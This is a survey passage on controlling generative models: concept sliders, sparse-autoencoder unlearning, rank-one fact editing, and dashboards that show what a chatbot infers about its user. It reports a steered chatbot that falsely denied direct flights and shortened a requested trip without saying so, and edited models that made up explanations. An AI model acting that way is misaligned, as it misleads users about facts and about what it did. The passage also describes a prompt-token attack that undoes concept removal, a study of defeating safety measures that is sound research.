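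The researchers used two artificial datasets, so they knew the right answer in advance. One contained simple shapes that varied in type, size, rotation and position. The other contained wavy lines, each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. For each dataset they compared three models. One had a slider for each of the factors that generated the data. The autoencoder had learned to compress the data into five numbers without any pressure to keep the factors apart, and the variational autoencoder had a constraint that tends to separate them. Fifteen people recruited online tried all three models on each dataset, with these average completion rates:

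| Model behind the sliders | Shapes | Wavy lines |
|---|---|---|
| One slider per true factor | 75% | 83% |
| Variational autoencoder | 51% | 63% |
| Autoencoder | 15% | 34% |

Other participants did a more conventional task, in which they saw a picture and guessed whether one hidden slider was low, medium or high, using sample pictures for each setting. They then rated whether the slider made sense to them, and the ratings were almost identical for all the models. In one version of the task, people guessed more accurately with the autoencoder on the wavy lines (81%) than with the true factors (65%). Interviews suggested that participants were matching pictures by eye without trying to understand the sliders. The task also put some of the true factors at a disadvantage, because a rotation near zero looks just like a rotation near a full turn.

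A rating records whether people feel they understand something, even if they can't use that understanding. Reconstruction requires them to choose a slider, move it in the right direction and stop at the right point, and they see at once if they were wrong. Ratings can still be useful, because people seem to judge their understanding better once they have had to use it. In a later study with handwritten digits, students rated their understanding after doing the reconstruction task. With five-number models, they gave the clearest one 3.6 out of 5 and the autoencoder 1.4.

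Trial and error doesn't seem to explain the results, although some participants tried it with the autoencoder, moving one slider at a time while watching the percentage. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time. If trial and error explained the results, people should do best with models that can produce only a few pictures, since there are fewer wrong answers to rule out. Instead, they did best with the true-factor model, which could reproduce every wavy line exactly. Performance also improved most consistently during the task with the clearer models, which suggests that participants were learning what the sliders did.

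Every target in the test comes from the model itself, so some setting of the sliders always reaches it. The test therefore doesn't cover users who want something the model may be unable to produce, such as a painter who wants a door in the sky. Ross and colleagues also warn that dozens of sliders may overwhelm people, and eight of the ten students complained that the matching percentage didn't reflect how similar the pictures looked.

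### Concept sliders for diffusion models

A diffusion model already has a text prompt, but small changes to the prompt often rearrange the whole picture, and words are a poor way to specify exactly how old a face should look. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, add a small set of extra weights for each concept. If W₀ stands for the original weights in one layer, the slider changes them to

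W = W₀ + αBA

Here α is the position of the slider, and A and B are two thin matrices that a short training run has fitted to the concept. This technique is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a layer with 1,000 × 1,000 weights, A and B at rank 4 contain 8,000 numbers in total, compared with a million in the full layer. Moving the slider changes the model's parameters, so it is an edit, but it is as easy to undo as steering because setting α to 0 restores the original model.

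At each step, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the picture so that it can be removed. To make an age slider, training teaches the adjusted model to imitate this combination of the original model's predictions:

prediction for "person" + η × (prediction for "old person" − prediction for "young person")

The number η sets how strongly training pushes towards old age. The model may associate "old person" with a particular race or gender, and the difference then includes that association too. Gandikota and colleagues therefore add up the differences from several pairs, such as "old Asian person" and "young Asian person", because whatever appears on both sides of a pair tends to cancel out.

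They tested the age slider on 2,500 images. With this precaution, race or gender changed along with age in 10% of images, compared with 36% when they trained the slider on a single pair. The precaution protects only the attributes that the slider's maker lists. *Text Slider* (2025), which trains its sliders on the part of the model that processes the prompt, also warns that a "smile" slider can change a person's age or gender, and it too needs a list of concepts to preserve.

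Using the slider only in the later steps helps keep the rest of the picture intact, because the original model settles the composition in the early steps. Turning the slider on later changes the layout less but also weakens the effect on the concept.

Sliders can also control features that are hard to describe in words. Gandikota and colleagues found units in StyleGAN, a GAN that generates faces, that alter the cheekbones or the distance between the eyes. They used the GAN to make pairs of faces, one with the unit turned down and one with it turned up, and trained diffusion sliders on the pairs. This method can transfer controls found in one model to a quite different one.

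Another slider repairs hands, which diffusion models of the time often drew with missing or extra fingers. Raters saw distorted hands in 62% of 150 images made without the slider and 22% of 150 made with it. In 80% of pairs, most raters found the image made with a more general repair slider more realistic, yet the Fréchet Inception Distance improved when the researchers moved that slider the opposite way, towards distortion. This is a reason to give the human ratings more weight than the distance scores in the GAN repair experiment too.

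More recent sliders need less training or are simpler. *FreeSliders* (2025) requires no training and extends the idea to audio and video. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains a single adapter that produces the same scene with the light on or off, depending on whether the adapter's weight is positive or negative.

### Good detectors can be bad controls

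Making a separate slider for every concept is slow, so researchers have also looked for controls that already exist inside diffusion models. They use sparse autoencoders to split the models' activations into features. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) found that switching on such features changed images in recognisable ways, and that features learned from a fast model also worked in a slower, related model. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses one sparse autoencoder to cover 52 facial attributes, including age and necklaces.

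Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, measured the side effects of using such features to remove objects. The features were good at locating an object, such as a horse, in the picture. To remove the horse, existing tools push the activations away from its feature by an amount that someone has to choose for each object. The horse stays if the push is too weak, but a push strong enough to remove it often leaves grey patches or ruins the picture. An automatic judge found such artifacts in 43% to 61% of the altered images, compared with 1% to 2% of images from the unaltered models.

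This probably happens because the push produces activations the model never encounters in normal use. At a typical strength, between 19% and 84% of the activation values fell outside their usual distribution, depending on the tool. Cassano and colleagues therefore used the features only to find the object. They replaced the activations at those positions, and just around them, with activations copied from elsewhere in the same picture. The table compares the two approaches for four sets of features, three in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the last in SDXL Turbo. "Removed" is the share of images in which a classifier no longer recognised the object.

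| Features from | Artifacts, pushing | Artifacts, replacing | Removed, pushing | Removed, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% | 16.3% | 87.2% | 85.4% |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8% | 15.5% | 94.7% | 91.4% |
| G-SAE | 43.1% | 22.5% | 78.1% | 94.0% |
| SDXL Turbo features | 61.0% | 8.0% | 13.9% | 14.4% |

The last row has the cleanest pictures, but the object was still there in most of them, so a low artifact rate means little unless the removal also worked. Results also vary widely between objects, which the averages don't show. With the SAeUron features, replacement cut artifacts from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and it made no difference for humans.

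The automatic judge also missed many artifacts. When 18 people looked at a sample of 150 images, they found artifacts in 90.7% of those altered with SAEmnesia, while the judge had found them in 39.5%. For replacement, the figures were close, at 10.0% for the people and 14.0% for the judge. The advantage of replacement is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

GAN Dissection had a similar safeguard when it added objects, because it set each door unit to that unit's average value in places with a door. This may be part of why its doors looked natural, though the models are too different for a proper comparison. The drawback is that replacement has no adjustable strength, so it can remove a horse but can't make it slightly smaller.

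It also doesn't reliably stop people from generating forbidden content. Cassano and colleagues had an attacking program search for five tokens, or word fragments, to add before the prompt. With the SAEmnesia features, the attack lowered the success rate of removal by replacement from 91.1% to 56.2%.

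## Rewriting a rule: lasting edits to a model's weights

Switching units on in GANPaint changes only the current picture, so a user who wants trees on every church has to paint them into each picture separately. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents an interface that edits the generator's weights instead, so a single edit affects every picture it produces afterwards. Other researchers have since used the same mathematics to edit image classifiers and the facts in language models, with much more disputed results.

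### Copy, paste and context

Suppose the generator makes pictures of horses. The user brushes over a rider's hat to copy it and pastes it onto a horse's head in another picture, then marks the heads of a few more horses to show where the new rule should apply. About eight seconds later, the generator puts hats on horses of various shapes and sizes, although its training photographs contained no horses in hats.

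The last step is needed because one pasted example is ambiguous. The user might want hats on all horses, or only on brown ones facing left. Marking several heads lets the software identify what the intended places have in common.

### A layer as a memory

Bau and colleagues treat one layer as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key is the list of activations that reaches the layer at one position in the picture, and the value is the layer's output there. In one example, a key has 512 numbers and a value has 2,304, which describe a small patch of the scene. Similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers, produce similar keys, so changing the value for that key changes towers everywhere.

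The lookup is a multiplication, v = Wk, where W is the layer's weight matrix. Such a memory is free of errors if all its keys are at right angles to each other, but there can be only as many of those as there are numbers in a key. A trained layer handles far more keys than that, so they overlap, and changing the value for one key also affects others. The edit should therefore return exactly the new value for the chosen key and disturb the other outputs as little as possible. If the layer only multiplies, the best solution is

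W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here W′ is the edited matrix, k* is the chosen key and v* is its new value. The difference v* − Wk* is the gap between the output the user wants and the current one. The matrix C is the sum of kkᵀ over all the keys k that the layer normally receives. Its inverse is C⁻¹, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that W′k* equals v*.

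The formula comes from minimising the total squared error over the old keys while requiring W′k* = v*. This gives W′C = WC + Λk*ᵀ, where Λ is an unknown column of numbers. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, and the requirement then determines Λ. Every row of the change is a multiple of (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, so this is called a rank-one update.

A small example shows where side effects come from. Let W and C both be the two-dimensional identity matrix, so the layer returns each key unchanged. The user wants the layer to return (0, 1) for the key (1, 0). The gap between the desired and current outputs is (−1, 1), and the edited matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

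| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key, so its output stays the same. The key (0.6, 0.8) points partly in the direction of the edited key, so its output changes by 0.6 of the gap, although the edit wasn't meant to affect it. The 2024 paper *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* attributes the unwanted side effects of editing language models mainly to this kind of correlation between their internal representations.

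The matrix C limits how much an edit changes the outputs for common keys. In the example, C is the identity because the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) occur once each. If (0.6, 0.8) also occurs nine times, the same edit moves its output only to about (0.51, 0.89). But the output for (0, 1), which did not change before, now moves to about (0.64, 0.36). The formula keeps changes small for frequent keys by allowing larger ones for rare keys, so an edit can look harmless on typical inputs and still do damage on unusual ones.

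Layers in an image generator also contain steps that aren't simple multiplications, so Bau and colleagues kept the direction C⁻¹k* from the formula but found Λ by trial and adjustment.

### Spires, smiles and watermarks

The researchers compared their method with fine-tuning, which here meant further training all the weights on the user's example. When they edited a church generator to turn domes into spires, their method changed 92% of the dome pixels as intended, compared with 41% for fine-tuning. Both methods did worse at turning domes into trees, with 49% for theirs and 10% for fine-tuning.

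A face generator was harder to change. The edit raised the share of smiling faces from 78% to 84%. Fine-tuning raised it to 86% but altered the rest of the picture ten times as much, on a measure of how different two images look.

The church generator had also learned to add watermarks like those on stock photographs. A set of 1,000 images had 64 in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off 30 units, the GANPaint technique, left six at the bottom, and switching off 60 left four but began to distort the buildings. A rank-one edit removed all the watermarks. Its target was a picture from which the cruder method had removed the watermark.

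### Snowy roads and the word "iPod"

An image classifier also has layers that turn keys into values, although it generates no picture to paste into. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) wanted a classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads, which were rare in its training data. They took one photograph of a police van, marked the road and covered it with snow texture. They then edited a layer to map the key from the snowy version to the value from the original, so that it treated snowy road as road.

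They tested the edit on real photographs of seven other kinds of object, from school buses to traffic lights, using about 20 photographs for most kinds. The edit reduced the classifier's errors on these photographs, whereas fine-tuning on the same example didn't help. The researchers also checked 246 ordinary test images that contained snow, because the edit might have made the classifier worse on them. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, which means the classifier got three fewer images right.

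CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, classifies a teapot as an iPod if someone sticks a handwritten "iPod" label on it. The researchers also used one example to edit a layer of CLIP so that it treats the written word as a blank patch. This fixed every error on their six labelled household objects. Fine-tuning fixed many of the errors too, but the model then tended either to classify anything labelled "iPod" as a teapot, the object in the training example, or to recognise fewer real iPods.

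Because six objects make a small test, Santurkar and colleagues also generated a large one. They used software to find an object or surface, such as a wheel, in many images and give it a new texture, such as wood. They edited the classifier with three examples from one class, such as cars, and tested it on other classes with wooden wheels. Editing often cut errors on those classes by more than 20 percentage points, while fine-tuning usually caused more errors than it fixed. They excluded any settings that lowered overall accuracy by more than 0.25%, so the results show what careful editing can do. They also excluded cases where the altered object was what identified the image, because a classifier taught to ignore snow, for example, could no longer recognise a class identifiable only by its snow.

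### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) applies the formula to facts in language models. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where a model retrieves a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They ran the model on a prompt about the Space Needle and recorded its activations. Then they added noise to the name, which made "Seattle" less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run, restoring one recorded activation at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

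Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each word separately, so ROME makes its edits there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a 2023 study, reports "surprising differences" between locating facts in this way and editing them, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

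To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME averages the activations at the end of the name over 50 random sentence openings and uses the result as the key. It then searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris" while leaving its continuation of "Space Needle is a" mostly unchanged. The matrix C comes from a sample of Wikipedia text. ROME can use the formula directly because the part of the layer it edits is a plain matrix multiplication.

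Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false facts because a model might already produce true ones. The table gives their results for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on 7,500 edits made one at a time. The last column covers similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle, for which the model's answers should not change.

| | New fact, original wording | New fact, paraphrased | Similar subjects unaffected |
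|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as the inventor of the first vaccine but still described Robert Millikan as a physicist. Some rival methods changed Millikan's field to medicine too. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the inserted facts than text from a constrained form of fine-tuning, but somewhat less fluent.

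In these percentages, an edit counted as a success if the model gave "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle", even if it would have written something else.

### Why 96% became 38.5%

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested editing on questions that a model had answered wrongly. The researchers edited in the right answer, asked the question again and let the model reply in its own words. Earlier tests had reported success rates of about 96%, but in this test six methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, with ROME reaching 58.5%.

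Most of the difference came from the scoring. Many earlier tests used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer word by word as it writes, so an early mistake can't lead to others. They also cut the reply off at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues asked an edited model who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, it wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. With Llama-3-8b, letting replies run to their natural end lowered ROME's success rate from 95% to 48%. When the prompt included instructions for answering, the drop was smaller, from 78% to 56%.

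A reply that repeats Röntgen's name three times still tells the reader who won the prize, so part of the drop reflects repetitive writing rather than a missing fact. But other replies went on to add false information. A company that wants to correct a chatbot would have to fix both problems.

### Facts have consequences

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France and conclude that a visitor from London could get there by train. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a test of such consequences and found that editing methods often missed them. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), models do worst on questions that require combining two facts, such as who is president of the country where the Space Needle stands.

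ROME's design helps explain this. Its key represents the subject, so an edit changes what follows from "Space Needle" but not what follows from "Seattle". Meng and colleagues acknowledged that stopping the model from naming the Space Needle as Seattle's landmark requires another edit. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts, but somebody still has to decide how far to extend it.

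Edits can also fail in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that an edited model could produce the right next word but then return to the outdated fact in its reasoning. Sometimes the model made up a plausible explanation to reconcile the two.

### A thousand corrections

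A model in use would need many corrections over time. After 1,000 edits in sequence, Yang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 9.3% across the methods and models they tested. ROME's success rate fell to 0.1%. A form of fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%, but badly damaged answers to unrelated questions. When they made 100 edits in five batches, the edits in the first batch worked well initially but less well after each new batch.

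Ren and colleagues propose an explanation. Some directions in a model's activations normally carry almost no signal, so even a small change there is relatively large. They measure this as

R = √n |c| / σ

where c is the shift that an edit causes along a direction and σ/√n is the usual size of the activations along it, calculated from n samples. A shift of 0.01 is negligible where the usual size is 10, but where it is 0.001, the shift is ten times the normal signal. If successive edits push the same way, R grows in proportion to their number.

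The evidence for this theory is mixed. Larger values of R were associated with less successful edits for ROME and for MEMIT, its successor for editing many facts at once, but not for the newer method AlphaEdit. A large relative change in a quiet direction may also be harmless if the rest of the network doesn't use that direction. Ren and colleagues describe the theory as a hypothesis that further tests could refute.

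AlphaEdit limits edits to directions that the model's existing knowledge does not use, much as the edit in the example above did not affect the key (0, 1). *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) counts it among the widely used current editors. The next table shows some of Ren and colleagues' results for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. SCR stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, leaving the weights unchanged. All scores are out of 100.

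| Method | Edited fact, after one edit | Edited facts, after the full sequence | Related questions, after the sequence | Unrelated questions, after the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 15.5 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 46.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 90.0 | 45.3 | 15.5 |

The unedited model scored only 15.5 on the unrelated questions, so AlphaEdit's 8.0 is a loss of about half. AlphaEdit also kept the model's mathematical reasoning almost intact after 100 edits. SCR seems to come from the same research group, so an independent comparison would be useful, but its lead is large and agrees with the 2023 result for facts placed in the prompt. Its main drawback is that the software has to look up facts and the model has to read them for every question, which adds a delay that an edit to the weights avoids.

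Some newer methods aim to withstand long sequences of edits. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) confirms that earlier methods deteriorate badly over 4,000 edits. It reports that multiplying the weights by a matrix that rotates them without stretching them preserves the model's general abilities. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) reports a shorter limit. Its method outperformed rival methods for up to 40 edits on one model, but on another its overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

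Models that handle images as well as text have similar trouble. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) introduces an editor whose performance fell to nearly zero after ten edits, probably because it was trained on the original weights and each edit moved the model further from them. A rival editor designed for sequences of edits stayed steady through 100. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports sharp drops by 50 edits with every method tested. Long sequences may be a solvable problem, but someone other than the developer needs to test any claim to have solved it.

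Such tests also need to cover the abilities that editing might damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to each of five combinations of model and editing method. In three of them, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell to the level of guessing. Yet the edits still had a success rate of 100%, and the usual check on unrelated facts showed no damage.

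A gentler method left the MMLU score unchanged but caused damage that was harder to notice. Anand showed the model passages that contradicted answers it had learned in training and measured how strongly it preferred its own answer to the one in the passage. The unedited model's preference varied a good deal from fact to fact. After the edits, it varied 36% less, even for facts nobody had edited, so the model distinguished less between passages to accept and passages to reject. This change could cause serious errors in a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents, and a standard editing test would not detect it.

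### Who can make these edits?

Bau and colleagues designed their copy-and-paste interface for novices, and it needs no code. But in their user study, people judged only how realistic the edited pictures looked, so it's unclear whether novices can use it to make the rule they want. The harder edits also took more preparation. To make a kitchen generator dim the reflections on a table when a window appears, the researchers prepared 15 pairs of scenes and marked the reflections by hand.

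The later work mostly serves programmers. Santurkar and colleagues released code and warned that their edits require manual work and expertise. ROME came with an interactive notebook, a document containing code that the reader can run. Fact editors with an interface for non-programmers seem to be rare, if any exist.

A form with boxes for a subject and a new fact wouldn't be hard to build, but its users would struggle to find out what else an edit had changed. A language model has nothing comparable to the whole curve that GAM Changer users can see before and after an edit, so the form would have to run a large set of test questions after each edit and show which answers had changed. Going by Anand's results, those questions should cover general ability and how the model handles evidence, as well as neighbouring facts.

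Undoing an edit can also affect later ones. If the edit was the most recent, subtracting the same rank-one matrix restores the old weights exactly. But each edit is calculated from weights that already include the earlier ones, so removing one from the middle of a sequence can keep later edits from producing the intended facts. Restoring a saved copy of the weights avoids this but loses all changes made since that copy.

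A model may also contain edits that somebody else made. Meng and colleagues warn that people could use their method to insert misinformation. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that a rank-one edit leaves a pattern in the weights that can reveal which layer was edited. This may help an auditor who has access to the weights.

WeightLab, a more recent set of editing tools, is designed for language models to use. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes 16 tools with which a language model can test an image network, read its weights and change up to 65,536 of them at a time. The language model is allowed 20 tests, 30 readings and eight edits per task. It receives the network's activations and predictions, but not the images. A person could use such a system to request a change in plain words, but this would return to the conversational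 interface that direct manipulation was meant to replace. The person would also depend on the language model to choose the edit and notice its side effects.

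## TalkTuner: correcting what a chatbot infers about its user

TalkTuner is a chatbot with a dashboard that shows what the model has inferred about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The user can correct an inference, and the chatbot then answers as if the correction were true. This is steering, so the effect ends when the user removes the correction. Users can check the inferences against what they know about themselves, whereas someone who edits facts in a language model needs a long list of test questions to find out what has changed.

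Chen, Wu and colleagues built TalkTuner as a design probe, a working prototype meant to draw out reactions and questions (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024). They did not expect its readings to be perfectly reliable. They compare it to the first fuel gauges in cars, which swung wildly as the car moved but still showed whether any fuel was left.

### Why a chatbot might need a dashboard

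The idea comes from a speculative essay by two members of the same team, *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023). They argue that a sophisticated AI system should have a dashboard, as other complicated devices do, because text alone doesn't tell people enough about what the system is doing. They assume that neural networks contain interpretable models of parts of the world, and guess that for many systems the two most important are the models of the user and of the system itself. *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), a later version of the proposal, adds a model of the world to these two.

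A user model in this sense is whatever information about the user a chatbot's activations contain. Developers don't have to program it in, because a network predicts text better if it learns to pick up clues about who is writing. A ten-year-old and a retired lawyer, for example, tend to finish the same sentence differently. These clues can affect the advice a chatbot gives. If two people ask for help planning a weekend in Rome, and the chatbot suggests hostels to one and expensive hotels to the other, neither can tell from their own reply that it has inferred their income.

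### Reading an age from activations

Chen and colleagues looked for a user model in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters. They needed conversations labelled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Real conversations rarely have reliable labels, so they used synthetic conversations in which a language model played a user with a given attribute.

They then trained linear probes on the activations that these conversations produced. A probe for "older adult" converts its weighted sum of the activations into a probability, with the same formula that turns a patient's total log-odds into a risk:

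p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose w = (0.8, −0.4) and b = −1. For activations of (3, 1), the total is 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1, and the probe gives a probability of 73% that the user is an older adult. For (1, 2), the total is −1 and the probability is 27%. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and the chatbot stays unchanged.

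An accurate probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the information, but not that the chatbot uses it. Huang and colleagues make the same point about AI systems that screen job applicants, where a model may detect a candidate's gender without the gender affecting its recommendation. To find out whether the chatbot uses the information, the researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes, as with GANPaint's tree units.

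When a language model plays a woman with little schooling in a synthetic conversation, it writes what it associates with such a woman, so the probe may partly learn to recognise stereotypes. Testing the probe on more synthetic conversations would not reveal this, because they would contain the same stereotypes. It has to be tested on conversations with real users to show how well it works for them.

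### One probe to read and another to control

Chen and colleagues trained two sets of probes on activations from different points in the conversation. For the reading probes, the software adds the start of a chatbot remark about the user, cut off just before it states the attribute in question, such as age, and takes the activations at that point. The control probes use the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot replies.

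To make the chatbot treat the user as an older adult, the software takes the direction given by the control probe's weights, multiplies it by 8, and adds the result to the activations in each of layers 20 to 29 of the 40-layer network. The researchers tested each attribute on 30 questions and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies suited the intended kind of user. The success rates ranged from 0.93 to 1.00.

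These rates measure whether the intended change was recognisable, not whether the rest of the reply was still correct. A judge looking for signs of a tight budget could count a reply as a success even if it contained a false statement.

The reading probes were better at identifying attributes, but the control probes were better at changing replies. This seems to be because the chatbot is doing a different task at each position. When it is about to name the user's age, its activations reflect that task. At the end of a request for travel advice, they reflect the task of answering the request, and information about the user has to act there to affect the advice.

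A probe can read an attribute accurately and still be useless for controlling the model. Suppose activations consist of two numbers, and later layers use only the first to compute a recommendation. Younger users produce (1, 1) and older users produce (2, 5). A probe that uses only the second number separates the two groups perfectly and with a wide margin, but adding 8 to that number changes the probe's reading without changing the recommendation. Cassano and colleagues found the same weakness in the features of diffusion models.

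For the person at the dashboard, this means that the displayed inference and the correction depend on different measurements.

### What users saw and what they wanted

The dashboard sits next to the chat and updates during the conversation, showing how strongly the model's activations point to each category. To correct an inference, the user pins an attribute to a category, and the software steers every reply toward that category until the user removes the pin. Users choose the category but not the strength of the steering, so they don't have to interpret a slider whose numbers have no clear unit, but they also can't ask for a slightly gentler adjustment.

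In a within-subjects study, 19 people each used three versions of the system: a plain chatbot, one with a read-only dashboard, and one whose dashboard also had controls. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's readings matched what participants said about themselves 78% of the time on average, well above chance. Earlier readings were less accurate because the model had less information about the user.

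Across all turns, the readings were correct 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Chen and colleagues caution that this gap is based on few users. There were only 19 people in total, so inaccurate readings for a couple of women could account for much of it. If the gap is real, women would have to correct the chatbot more often than men to get the same treatment.

Participants valued the controls, rating their wish for control buttons at 6.00 on a seven-point scale. Some were also uncomfortable seeing that the chatbot had been profiling them, and worried about their privacy. The plain chatbot made the same inferences without showing them, so this discomfort is as much a reason to include the dashboard as to leave it out.

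### A shorter holiday for a poorer user

When the user's socioeconomic status was set to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii. With the same setting, it planned only eight days when asked for a ten-day trip.

A cheaper hotel would have been a reasonable response to a low budget, but whether a direct flight exists does not depend on who is asking, and the user had stated the length of the trip. The chatbot also didn't mention that it had shortened the trip to save money. The dashboard would have shown low status in both cases, matching the setting, but it doesn't show which facts changed along with it. Users could notice these side effects only by comparing the reply with an earlier one or by already knowing the answer.

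Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) writes that the controls let users interrogate the model, correct it and experiment with it. In the travel examples, correcting the model helps only when its inference is wrong. Suppose the chatbot wrongly infers that a surgeon is poor. She can pin her status to high, and if the short itinerary came from the mistaken inference, she should get her ten days back. But a cleaner who has little money gets the short itinerary because of an accurate inference, so correcting the profile can't help him. He would have to pretend to be rich to get the trip he asked for, and might then get hotels he can't afford.

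His problem is the link between the attribute and the answer, which the pin doesn't change. A developer could work on that link for everyone, including people who never open a dashboard. If it is left to users, each of them has to spot the bias, and those who know the least about flights and prices are the least likely to do so.

The controls are more convincing as a way to reveal bias. Asking the same question with socioeconomic status pinned low and then high resembles experiments in which researchers send employers identical applications under different names. Because the wording is the same both times, a difference between the replies can't come from how rich and poor people phrase things.

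Users making such a comparison should repeat each setting several times, because chatbots can give different answers to the same question even without steering. The push may also be stronger than anything an ordinary conversation produces. The denial about Hawaii came when software added a large fixed amount to ten layers, and an ordinary user whom the model takes to be poor may or may not get the same false answer. To find out, researchers could collect conversations in which the reading is low without any pin and check whether the errors appear there too.

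User control makes most sense where people reasonably want different things. One older adult may like exercise plans adapted to their age, while another finds them patronising. Neither the developer nor the model can decide this for them, and a pin lets each user get the plan they prefer without explaining why in the chat.

### Who else can read the profile?

Huang and colleagues point out that language models already infer location, income and demographic details from innocuous text. Companies could use such inferences to tailor persuasive messages or target advertisements. The software behind a dashboard turns these existing inferences from thousands of unlabelled numbers into a short profile that someone can store, sell or search. An advertiser could read that profile with the same probe that shows it to the user.

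Correcting the chatbot's guesses can also reduce a user's privacy. A user who changes "young adult" to "older adult" has probably given their real age group, and if the company records the change, it knows more about the user than it did before the dashboard existed. A privacy-conscious user might prefer to leave the wrong guess alone, which defeats the purpose of the tool.

Huang and colleagues argue that people should have rights to see such information, correct it, erase it and take it elsewhere. A pin provides very little of this. It changes how the chatbot uses the conversation, but the text that led to the inference remains, as does any copy of the profile the software has saved.

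Correcting inferences would matter more with a chatbot that remembers its users for months. Huang and colleagues imagine a tool for this called Latent Mirror, which nobody has built. In their example, a user wonders why the assistant keeps suggesting low-sodium recipes and short walks. The tool traces the suggestions to an inferred chronic illness and shows the conversation in which the user mentioned a symptom once in passing. The user could then suppress the inference and see whether the suggestions change. This would be more useful than TalkTuner's four fixed attributes, because people are unlikely to guess which of their remarks has shaped the advice they get. But the tool would need a detailed health profile that the user never agreed to provide.

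### Gauges for the chatbot's own behaviour

Later dashboards for the public have mostly shown the model of the system, the other half of Viégas and Wattenberg's proposal. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) uses the system prompt, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's role and manner, to predict how the chatbot will behave. It displays the prediction as a sunburst, a ring of wedges that grow longer as a trait gets stronger. The display covers eight pairs of opposites, such as empathetic and unempathetic or sycophantic and honest. Users can't drag the wedges, so if they dislike the prediction, they have to rewrite the prompt.

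The underlying vectors come from differences between average activations, as with the formality vector in the first section. To get a reading, a later version of the tool computes

score = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

where a is the list of activations just before the chatbot replies, v is the vector for the trait, and ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of the vector's entries. For the earlier formality vector, (2, −1), and activations of (3, 1), the score is 5 / 5 = 1. Subtracting the vector once would bring it to 0, so the score also says how much steering it would take to cancel the trait's reading. The software then rescales the scores so that users can compare traits.

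In the first study, 80 people designed a chatbot to give emotional support, and 42 of them saw the sunburst. Before seeing anything, all of them predicted how strongly their prompts would bring out each trait. Their average predictions were wrong for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. People expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores showed.

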